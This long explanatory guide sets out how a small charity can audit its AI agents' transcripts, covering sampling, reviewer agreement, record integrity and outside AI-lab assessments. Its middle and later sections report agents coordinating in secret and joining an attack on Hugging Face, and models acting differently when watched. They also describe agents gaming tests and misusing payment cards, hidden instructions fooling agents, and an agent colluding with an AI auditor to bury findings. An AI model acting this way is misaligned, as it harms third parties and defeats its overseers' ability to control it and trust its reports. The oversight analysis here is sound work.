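The same steps give 3/n for a clean sample of any size n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples above 30 and advises them to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate.

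The 1 per cent is an upper bound, the highest fault rate compatible with the sample at 95 per cent confidence. Reviewers who always calculate their bounds this way will set them too low at most one time in 20. An exact calculation, which allows for the list having only 12,000 tasks, puts the bound at 117 faulty tasks. Some software will give 1.2 per cent instead of 1 because it allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error rather than 5. Guidance from the University of York also uses 2.5 per cent, because an ordinary 95 per cent interval divides its 5 per cent of error between two ends. Either method is acceptable as long as the reviewers choose it before they see the results.

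A clean sample is weak evidence that no rare disaster occurred. Suppose three applicants wrote that they had a newborn baby and no heating, and the agent sent them the office's opening hours. Each of those tasks has a 97.5 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so there is about a 93 per cent chance (0.975³) that the reviewers read none of them. For an even chance of reading at least one, they would need to read nearly 2,500 transcripts, which would take about 250 hours.

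The calculations so far are based on the assumption that reviewers notice every fault in the material they check. Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013), in *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, tested something close to this at a Swedish hospital. Two expert teams, each with a nurse and two doctors, used different methods to look for harm caused by care in the same 350 randomly chosen records. One team found 94 per cent of the 160 events that the study eventually confirmed, and the other found 62 per cent.

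If the charity's reviewers notice 70 per cent of faults, they have to divide their upper bound by 0.7, which raises it to about 1.4 per cent, or roughly 170 tasks. They can roughly estimate their own detection rate if someone changes the names in 20 old transcripts with known faults and mixes them into the pile. Catching 14 of the 20 would suggest a rate of 70 per cent, though with so few transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. The estimate is also likely to be too high, because the known faults are ones that somebody has already found.

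If the reviewers instead find three faulty tasks among the 300, their best estimate of the fault rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. That is a range from 25 faulty tasks to almost 350. Trustees might reasonably accept 25 but call an emergency meeting over 350.

### Whether the agents are improving

Trustees will want to compare quarters, but 300 transcripts a quarter are far too few for that. If the true fault rate fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, reviewers would find an average of six faults in the first quarter and three in the next. But if the rate stayed at 1.5 per cent, two samples of 300 would still differ by three or more faults about four times in ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, reviewers would need to read about 2,300 transcripts each quarter, which would take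 230 hours.

Hospitals have had this problem even with much higher fault rates. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, describe a team in Linköping, Sweden, that read 20 random patient records every month for four years. The team found no significant change in the rate of harm, despite several campaigns to improve care. About a fifth of patients suffered harm, and reliably detecting a fall from 20 per cent to 15 would have taken some 900 records in each year, but the team read only 240. The campaigns may have failed, or they may have achieved a modest improvement that the team had little chance of detecting.

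The charity can learn more by combining its quarterly samples, provided that the reviewers keep the same definition of a fault. If they find no faults in four samples, totalling 1,200 transcripts, the upper bound on the fault rate for the year falls to 0.25%. That could still mean as many as 120 faults in 48,000 tasks, and the figure describes the whole year rather than the agents' current performance.

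### Reading more of the tasks that matter most

A simple random sample of 300 would contain about 225 enquiries, 60 grant screenings and 15 donor messages, so the reviewers would spend most of their time on enquiries, such as questions about opening hours. They can instead draw a separate random sample from each kind of task (stratified sampling). The table compares the two designs. Each "possible faults" column gives the exact upper bound on the number of faulty tasks of each kind if every sampled transcript of that kind is clean.

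| Kind of task | Tasks in the quarter | Simple random sample (average) | Possible faults if all clean | Stratified sample | Possible faults if all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 9,000 | 225 | 117 | 160 | 165 |
| Grant screenings | 2,400 | 60 | 115 | 100 | 69 |
| Donor messages | 600 | 15 | 107 | 40 | 41 |

Stratifying the sample leaves the reviewers less certain about enquiries but more certain about screenings, where mistakes do more harm. It also gives them a better chance of catching a failure that lasts only a day. Suppose a software update breaks the screening agent for one day and it wrongly rejects all 26 of that day's applicants. A simple random sample has a 48 per cent chance of including at least one of those rejections, and the stratified sample has a 67 per cent chance. Both samples take 30 hours to read.

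The improvement is worthwhile but limited. After reading 100 screenings and finding no faults, the reviewers still could not rule out that the agent had wrongly turned away about 70 households.

To estimate the overall fault rate from a stratified sample, the reviewers need to weight each stratum's result by its share of all tasks. If they find three faults, all among the 100 sampled screenings, the estimated fault rate for screenings is 3 per cent. That is about 72 of the 2,400 screenings, or 0.6 per cent of all 12,000 tasks. Dividing three by the 300 sampled tasks would give 1 per cent, which is too high because screenings make up a third of the sample but only a fifth of all tasks.

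### Transcripts chosen because something looks wrong

A random sample will probably miss the gravest cases, so the reviewers should also look for them directly whenever a rare failure would be serious and leaves a trace they can search for. They could read tasks that led to a complaint, decisions that staff later reversed, and payments far above the usual £300. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs with tool errors and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. These short runs might include one in which a screening agent rejected someone without opening her bank statement.

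Targeted reading cannot give an overall fault rate. If 12 out of 20 complaints prove to be justified, the reviewers learn how often complaints are justified, but not how often the other 11,980 tasks, which drew no complaints, contain faults. For the same reason, they cannot add the 12 to the faults in the random sample and divide by 320.

They should not take a lack of complaints as reassurance either. In Linköping, only 17 of the 271 harmful events (6.3 per cent) that the team found in patient records also appeared in the hospital's voluntary reporting system. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a systematic review that put the figure for general hospitals at about 4 per cent. Hospital reporting systems rely largely on staff, but the charity would rely on rejected applicants, who may not appeal.

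Many of the warning signs will be false alarms. In the comparison by Unbeck and colleagues, only 30 to 40 per cent of the signs the nurses looked for pointed to a real event, depending on the method. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a systematic review, found that only about one study in seven reported such figures. The charity's reviewers should record how often each sign leads to a real fault, so that they can drop the useless ones in later quarters.

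A targeted search works best when it finds a cause of error that reviewers can trace through the whole quarter. If one complaint reveals that the agent saw only the first page of a two-page bank statement, the reviewers can ask for a list of every application with a statement longer than one page. The charity can then count those cases and reopen them, so the reviewers no longer need to estimate how many there were.

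### What the transcripts leave out

A transcript of a rejection ends when the letter goes out, so reviewers can't tell from it whether the woman who asked for £300 then borrowed it from her sister, went to a loan shark or sat in the cold. In Linköping, about a fifth of the harmed patients had injuries that came to light only after they had gone home, and reviewers found these in later clinic and readmission records. The charity has no such records, but its reviewers could phone a few rejected applicants who have agreed to a call. Six calls are too few to produce a rate, but they might reveal, for example, that people read the letter as a permanent ban.

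A random sample also misses tasks that were never listed. An agent may have crashed before it saved anything, or a staff member may have used a chatbot on her own phone to answer an applicant. To look for gaps, the reviewers can take 20 bank payments, letters and emails and check whether each has a transcript. This will reveal only a large gap, because even if all 20 have one, up to 14 per cent of such records could still lack one.

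Reviewers should also ask for records of unfinished tasks. Dubois and colleagues mention removing incomplete runs when preparing records for analysis, which is sensible when measuring a model's abilities. But if a hardship fund's agent abandons an application halfway, the applicant is still waiting for an answer.

The agent may change during the quarter. If the supplier replaces the model two-thirds of the way through, only about 100 transcripts in a simple random sample of 300 will come from the new one. A clean result then supports an upper bound of about 3 per cent for the model the charity now uses. The tighter bound of 1 per cent applies only to the quarter's mix of old and new models. The same problem arises when staff rewrite the agent's instructions, which they may do far more often.

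Reviewers also have to consider whether people or agents behave differently when they expect a review. Staff who know that reviewers always look at the last month will take more care in that month. The charity should freeze the list of tasks on the last day of the quarter, and the reviewers should then sample tasks from all 13 weeks.

AI models can also behave differently when they think they are being watched. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that models have become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. This is a bigger problem for laboratory tests than for the charity, whose reviewers read ordinary work after the agents have finished it. But it could affect the charity's reviews if someone adds a line to the agents' instructions saying that outside reviewers will read their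 transcripts. The reviewers should read the instructions and search the transcripts for words such as "test".

### When two reviewers disagree

One careful reader is usually enough to answer a factual question, such as whether a letter mentions an appeal. For a judgement, such as whether the letter was humane, Dubois and colleagues recommend several readers, who should not know what result anyone expects.

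Two readers can agree and still miss many events. In the Swedish comparison, the doctors within each team separately read some of the same records and agreed in 93 and 88 per cent of cases on whether care had caused the harm. The team with 88 per cent agreement had found only 62 per cent of the events. Its doctors were judging records that their nurse had passed to them, so their agreement could not reveal events that she had overlooked. *Transect* (2026), a paper about a tool for reading long agent transcripts, notes that agreement between judges does not establish validity. Checking validity requires comparing their answers with a trusted one, usually an expert's.

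Percentage agreement can make reviewers look more consistent than they are, especially when faults are rare. Suppose both of the charity's reviewers read the same 300 transcripts and each flags six as faulty, but only three of the six are the same. They agree on 294 out of 300, or 98 per cent. Two people who each flagged six transcripts at random would still agree on about 96 per cent, because both would leave almost every transcript unflagged.

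Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.98 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. The Estonian paper cites an average of 0.65 for reviewers of hospital records.

The overlap between the two reviewers' flags gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Each reviewer flagged six faults, and three of these were the same. If all the flags are correct, this suggests that each reviewer notices about half of all faults. The sample would then contain about 12 faults, of which the reviewers found nine and missed about three. The true total is probably higher, since a fault that is hard for one person to spot tends to be hard for the other.

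The charity's reviewers do not have the 60 hours it would take to read everything twice. They can use the planted transcripts to find out how much they miss in less time. A second reviewer should read only the transcripts that the first flagged or was unsure about, without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

Many disagreements will disappear once the reviewers discuss them. When the doctors in the Swedish study examined events that only the other team had found, the weaker team's total rose from 99 to 137 of the 160. Its members had mostly missed those events, and accepted them once somebody pointed them out. If the charity's reviewers still disagree, perhaps over whether a loan from a relative should count as income, they should record both views, because averaging them would hide a real question about the charity's rules.

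### What the staff's own fault rate would be

A fault rate of 1 per cent may sound good or bad depending on the comparison. The fairest comparison is with the people who did the work before, but few organisations know how many mistakes they made. Hospitals that have checked found many. Unbeck and colleagues found harm caused by care in 30 per cent of the records they reviewed, and Rutberg and colleagues found it in 20.5 per cent. The reviewers in both studies considered most of this harm preventable.

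The charity can't use those figures as its own baseline, because many people treat a hospital patient over days and the injuries counted include infections. But the figures are a reason to doubt that staff made hardly any mistakes. To estimate how often staff made them, the reviewers could take 100 random applications that staff decided before the agents arrived and judge them by the same definition of a material fault. Somebody should first remove anything that shows who made each decision, leaving the application, the evidence and the reply.

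Suppose the reviewers find five faults in 100 decisions by the charity's staff and one in 100 by its agent. This would not be enough for the charity to claim that its agent is five times as accurate, because a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in five if the two were equally good. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fault rate is 1.6 to 11 per cent for the staff and almost zero to 5.4 per cent for the agent.

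Old paper files may also understate staff errors, because a clerk who misread a bank statement left no record of how she read it. The mix of cases may have changed as well, particularly if the agent now passes the difficult ones to a person. A clerk might misread one statement, whereas an agent with a bad instruction can make the same error for every applicant until somebody notices. Trustees should therefore ask how many faults there were and how many people each cause affected.

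### How three people reviewed some 1,200 agents

The charity's problem is much smaller than the one three outsiders faced at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 of the company's agents, which should have been working in isolation on a cybersecurity test, had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to find out what the agents had done and why. They had six days on OpenAI's premises to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

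The reviewers' best decision was to test whether they had the whole record. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The reviewers drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in their set. OpenAI then repeated the exercise on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. Without this check, the reviewers might have based their account of the whole incident on those transcripts alone.

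OpenAI invited METR back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, including some METR already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, linked six more to an agent in the set, and failed to link one. It concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. That is a fair best estimate, although one failure in 100 is also compatible with almost 5 per cent of the messages coming from agents outside the set.

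The reviewers checked their own methods in a similar way. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so they estimated it from moments when an agent had happened to check a clock. They then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions and found their estimates correct to within a few minutes. They warned that an estimate could be hours off in stretches where agents seldom checked a clock.

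The reviewers could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they left most of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They used these tools to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, but for three of the 12 they did not have time to study and use much of the results. *Transect* calls this the "human attention bottleneck". The reviewers also did not learn until their third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

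The reviewers could not rule out that some agents had altered records without leaving signs, or that a few agents from other models had taken part. They could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it. Under the agreed scope, they also did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

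METR reported a good deal about what happened in one week in July, but its report does not show whether OpenAI's agents were safe, even though the reviewers used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The charity's donors should not expect two people with 45 hours to determine whether its agents are safe.

The investigation also shows why reviewers should be able to extend a review. OpenAI originally planned for two days, but at the end of them the reviewers told the company that they could not draw confident conclusions. Each further visit changed their report substantially. The charity's contract should let its reviewers request missing records and finish late if those records are slow to arrive.

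### A plan for 45 hours

The reviewers should check the list of tasks before reading, because METR's reviewers had to redo much of their analysis when they learned how much was missing. The plan uses the stratified sample and allows six minutes per transcript or record.

| Hours | Work | What the charity learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Agree what counts as a material fault, practise on five old transcripts each, and list every change of model or instructions during the quarter | Whether the two reviewers mean the same thing by a fault |
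| 2 | Trace 20 payments, letters and emails back to their transcripts | Whether the list has large gaps |
| 2 | Read the policies, compare the dates on all complaints, and search the rejection letters for the appeals sentence | Definite answers about documents and deadlines |
| 30 | Read random samples of 160 enquiries, 100 grant screenings and 40 donor messages | Fault rates or upper bounds for each kind of task |
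| 3 | Read 20 planted transcripts, mixed into the random samples, and give second readings to ten that one reviewer flagged or doubted | How many faults the reviewers miss, and where they disagree |
| 2 | Read 20 targeted transcripts: complaints, reversals and large sums | Causes that the charity can trace through the whole quarter |
| 1.5 | Telephone six rejected applicants for 15 minutes each | Consequences that no transcript contains |
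| 2.5 | Discuss disagreements, do the calculations and write up the findings | The review's results |

Two and a half hours is very little time for writing, and a quarter with a serious complaint will need more than 20 targeted transcripts. The reviewers should take the extra time from the enquiries. Reading 100 enquiries instead of 160 frees six hours. If the sample contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 1.8 per cent to 3, which the charity can tolerate for questions about opening hours. In one quarter of the first year, the reviewers should read only 60 enquiries and spend the ten hours saved on the 100 old decisions by staff.

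## Access, the reliability of records, and AI tools as reviewers

Every figure in the 45-hour plan depends on the transcripts being accurate and complete. Suppose the charity's reviewers read 300 transcripts, find no fault and conclude that at most about 1 per cent of the quarter's tasks were faulty. If the operations manager had removed 200 embarrassing tasks from the list before the sample was drawn, the reviewers would have reached the same figure.

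Staff can also make the records unreliable without meaning to deceive anyone. A manager might export only finished tasks because the unfinished ones clutter the file. A caseworker who corrects an applicant's income after a complaint might overwrite the figure the agent used. The agent's own notes can also mislead. If it writes "applicant told how to appeal" at the end of each task, a reviewer who reads the note instead of the letter to the applicant is relying on the agent's account of its own work.

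### Three grades for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way to grade these weaknesses. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the AI system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence without detection. The lowest of the three is the overall grade.

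| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Tools, filters or hosting, but a different version of the model | The organisation or its suppliers, but not the agent |
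| 2 | A separate organisation that the client hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | A supplier that fabricates a record before outsiders can witness it |
| 3 | A regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has an enforceable right of access | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Only someone who can defeat the secure hardware that produced the record |

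Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest of an audit's three grades because anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weak point. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the client's AI model to review the agent's own reports, the audit gets a 0. Averaging the grades would give it a 1 and hide the problem.

The lowest grade also hides differences in quality between audits. In the paper's calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 range from useless to fairly good, and some do better than audits with a 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades, which is the sensible way to use the scheme.

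#### Why nine AI judges can amount to two

The third column of the table matters because reviewers built from the same parts tend to miss the same faults. Suppose an agent and an AI reviewer each miss 10 per cent of the agent's faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, the reviewer will catch none of the faults the agent missed, and both will miss the full 10 per cent.

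A formula from survey sampling extends this to any number of reviewers. If n reviewers' misses have a correlation of ρ (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), the number of independent opinions they are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. Setting the formula equal to 2 for nine judges gives a ρ of about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. The agent and the reviewer in the example would miss 4.9 per cent of faults in common, nearly five times as many as if their mistakes were unrelated.

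Kohli's judges rated AI-written text, which is a different task from auditing, so Ghanem and Al-Bander call the comparison "indicative, not established". The comparison is still a good reason to doubt a supplier who offers five AI reviewers as if they were five people.

#### The 5.9 per cent figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would catch in an invented case. A company's agent checks invoices against orders and deliveries, and four things can go wrong:

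- hidden instructions in a supplier's note stop the agent from raising a warning
- the agent pays a duplicate invoice with altered bank details
- someone on the staff rewrites the log afterwards
- the agent and an AI auditor secretly cooperate to bury a finding

An internal team that uses an AI auditor from the agent's own model family and reads ordinary logs would catch and report 5.9 per cent of the first two kinds of fault that the agent had missed. It would catch none of the other two kinds.

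These figures follow from assumptions, and nobody has measured them. The 5.9 per cent comes from multiplying a 9.9 per cent chance that the AI auditor notices a fault by a 60 per cent chance that the team reports it. The 9.9 per cent follows mainly from the assumption that 90 per cent of the AI auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent, and the 60 per cent is itself an assumption. Across the paper's range of plausible values, the result varies from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The model also leaves out faults that the human members of the team find themselves.

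One comparison in the paper could mislead a client about how much it matters who controls the auditor. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family catches and reports only 8.9 per cent of the kinds of fault it handles worst, while an internal team with different AI components and highly secure records manages 51.6 per cent. An organisation that pays for an outside audit should ask which AI model the auditor uses. In the paper's model, however, an outside firm reports 90 per cent of what it catches, even when the client hires and pays it. In Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their outside auditors, the auditors reported about one in eight of the breaches that technicians found. If the model used a similar reporting rate, who controls the auditor would matter far more.

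### When nobody has altered the record but part of it is missing

A record that cannot be altered may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test that Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification company, ran on its records of 3,413 public web addresses. He excluded 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, it had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to read. A digital signature on one of those records would prove that nobody had changed it since, but the end of the page would still be missing.

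The example charity has the same problem with its two-page bank statements. The transcript correctly records that the agent received only one page. Secure storage would keep that transcript unchanged, but a reviewer who relied on it would still agree with the agent that the applicant earned too much.

Separately from the grades, Ghanem and Al-Bander ask that every important record include a statement of whether the reading finished, which population the record came from, and what was left out and why. Without that statement, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part she saw. For example, the charity's list of tasks could begin: "All 12,000 tasks started between 1 July and 30 September, including 35 that crashed. Excludes 14 test runs by staff." If the second sentence were "Excludes 900 duplicates", the reviewers would know to ask about the duplicates first.

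### Grading the example charity

If the charity hires and pays its two reviewers directly, it scores a 2 for control. If a local association of charities draws the reviewers by lot and pays them from a pool, the charity could reasonably score a 3, as long as the contract gives the reviewers an enforceable right to the records.

The scheme has no grade for an unpaid reviewer because it is based on the assumption that somebody always pays. I would grade her by who can appoint and dismiss her. A volunteer whom the director chose and can dismiss at will should get no more than a 2. If local advice agencies selected her for a fixed term and her rights are set out in a deed, she is at least as independent as an auditor paid by a regulator.

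The charity does well on shared components, with a grade of 3, because Ghanem and Al-Bander treat a person who repeats a check by hand as sharing no AI component with the agent. The reviewers keep that grade only if they open the bank statement the applicant uploaded. If they rely on the copy in the transcript, they see only the single page the agent saw. Any searches they make of the transcripts with an AI tool built on the screening agent's model get a 0 or a 1.

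The charity scores lowest on evidence, with a 1, because the agent's supplier stores the transcripts and several members of staff can edit them. Its overall grade is therefore also a 1. Better record-keeping would raise that grade and cost less than using more eminent reviewers, which would leave it unchanged.

### Cheap ways to make the records more reliable

The first improvement, which is free, is for the reviewers to draw the random sample themselves. The charity should then supply the transcripts within a day or give the reviewers a read-only account to download them from. If staff have three weeks to find the files, somebody may be tempted to edit them.

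The second is to send a copy of each transcript to an outside store as soon as the task ends. Many cloud storage services have a setting that lets a customer add files but not change or delete them for a fixed period. The association of charities could hold the account. The transcripts contain bank statements, so the charity would have to encrypt them and delete them on a fixed date. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this tension between keeping secure evidence and keeping less personal data, and suggest securing only the records that the conclusions depend on.

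A charity that would rather not copy bank statements can use a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one comma produces a different code. Every night, the charity's system could calculate a hash of that day's transcripts and email it to both reviewers. At the end of the quarter, the reviewers would recalculate the codes from the stored transcripts and compare them with the ones they received. This costs almost nothing and reveals nothing about applicants. It would bring the charity close to a score of 2 for evidence, although it would not catch a supplier that falsified a transcript during the day, before the hash was calculated.

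The third improvement is to compare the charity's totals with records that other organisations keep. If the transcripts show 400 approved grants and the bank shows 406 payments from the grants account, six payments need explaining. A member of staff may have approved them by phone, or six transcripts may have disappeared. The reviewers can also compare the number of rejection letters with the email provider's log, the number of applications with the web form's count, and the complaints register with the complaints inbox.

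Tracing 20 items back to their transcripts, as the 45-hour plan suggests, could miss a gap of up to 14 per cent. A full count can reveal a gap of 1.5 per cent, and takes about an hour with the right spreadsheets. The reviewers should match reference numbers as well as totals, because six missing records and six duplicates would cancel out in the totals. They should also get the bank's figures directly from its website, with the treasurer logged in beside them, because a spreadsheet of payments that the charity typed up itself is no more independent than the transcripts.

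### How well AI tools find faults

The reviewers have 12,000 transcripts and time to read 300, so they will consider using an AI tool to read the rest. Such tools did poorly in formal tests in 2025.

For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had people mark 841 errors in 148 records of agents' work, then asked AI models to find them. The best model scored 11 per cent on a measure that required both the right location and the right type of error. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 AI judges with experts on an easier question, whether an agent working on websites had completed its task, across 1,302 records. According to the experts, about three in ten of the runs that even the best AI judges passed were failures. Wrongly passing a case is the worse kind of mistake for a hardship fund, because nobody looks again at a case the tool has passed.

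The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. Its researchers used AI tools to inspect logs from a collection of 21,730 agent runs, and found agents that had searched for the test online instead of solving it, and others that had misused credit cards while booking flights. This is compatible with the poor scores elsewhere, because a tool that misses most faults can still find a few startling ones in a large set of logs, though it should not be used to count them.

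All three studies tested models well over a year old, and current ones are probably much better. The most relevant recent evidence comes from the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the output of their AI tools was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". This is one investigator's impression, not a measured error rate. The team's transcripts were also far longer and stranger than a hardship application, so a tool might do better at the charity.

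#### Testing the tool before trusting it

The reviewers need to know what share of faults a tool detects and how often it flags a sound task. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish both rates together, because a tool could detect every fault by flagging every task.

Suppose a tool detects 80 per cent of faulty tasks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones, which would be a good performance. If 120 of the quarter's 12,000 tasks are faulty, it will flag 96 of them, along with 594 sound ones. Only about one flagged task in seven would be faulty, and reading all 690 would take 69 hours. The reviewers would have to read a random selection of the flagged tasks or ask the tool a narrower question.

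They can estimate the false-flag rate quite well by running the tool on the random sample they have already read. If it flags 15 of 297 sound transcripts, the true rate is probably between 3 and 8 per cent. The share of faults the tool detects is much harder to estimate, because the random sample may contain only three faults or none. The 20 planted transcripts will help a little. The charity should also add every confirmed fault to a collection it can reuse each quarter, and repeat the test whenever the tool's supplier changes the model.

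### What a tool can do and what needs a person

The charity can safely give an AI tool work that a person can check quickly, such as listing every application with a bank statement longer than one page, pulling the dates out of complaints or sorting enquiries by subject. Where rejection letters explain the appeal process in unpredictable words, the reviewers should ask the tool to copy out the sentence that explains it, so that a person can confirm it at a glance. They then need to read in full only the letters where the tool found none.

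A person should read the random samples. If a tool read them and detected only half of all faults, the reviewers would have to double their upper bound, and they would seldom know the tool's detection rate well enough to make that correction. People should also decide whether a fault is material, speak to applicants and staff, and judge whether the income rule is fair. Ghanem and Al-Bander would allow AI systems to suggest lines of enquiry and produce evidence at any grade, but they require a named person to issue the opinion and to have the authority to withhold it.

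The tool should come from a different company than the agents' model. AI judges tend to rate text more highly when it resembles their own output, and an applicant's hidden instructions that fooled the screening agent could also fool a review tool built on the same model. Using a different supplier reduces this risk, although Kohli's results with nine judges suggest that much of it remains. The charity must also have a lawful basis for sharing applicants' bank statements with another company. Otherwise, the reviewers will have to remove the personal details first or do without the tool.

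### What outsiders can see inside AI laboratories

The charity could show its reviewers everything in a day, but AI laboratories hold trade secrets worth billions, and these often include the evidence about a model's dangers. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee.

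#### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Their jobs and terms differ.

Apollo Research has the largest known team. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert the company's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

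METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to give. A second METR project, on the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, has only preliminary agreement.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will have six weeks from early December and access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

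Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will help debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, rightly says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as a fourth independent opinion. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

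#### The limits on talking and publishing

Apollo's staff can speak freely only to those OpenAI employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to more people.

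Apollo can publish what it hears in an approved conversation only if it has independent evidence or formal confirmation from OpenAI, which the agreement calls an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in May. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI confirms it or if the logs show the gap. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

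The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. The rule about unapproved employees is much harder to defend. Someone who believes her manager is hiding a problem will not want the company to hear about her conversation before it has properly begun. The charity should tell all its staff that they may speak to the reviewers privately, without asking or informing the director.

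OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but the evidence for such a finding may well be confidential. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. Its complete report, including those results, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will read them.

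Transluce has negotiated a term under which it will publish a record of what it asked to see, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. Every reviewer should copy this term. Donors should know, for example, if the charity's reviewers asked for the supplier's error logs in three successive quarters and never received them.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its general protocols for assessors include conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a waiting period before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish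 them. Such a delay is fair when immediate publication would show criminals how to exploit a flaw, as long as the delay has a fixed end.

#### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' objections

OpenAI says that public reports from independent assessors can help people see more clearly how laboratories manage risks, and that access to its internal systems will help assessors find failures it had not anticipated. It also presents the programme as part of its White House accord commitments. In reply to critics, it told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

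The main objection is that this is much less than Sam Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

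Mowshowitz is more generous. He thinks people should be glad that OpenAI has voluntarily let in credible assessors, and should also say clearly that it has not kept Altman's promise. Both points seem right to me. The pilots could produce valuable findings about the training run and tests they cover, but they can't support a general claim that outsiders have checked OpenAI's safety, because OpenAI chose the assessors, agreed the questions and can withhold evidence.

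#### Anthropic and METR

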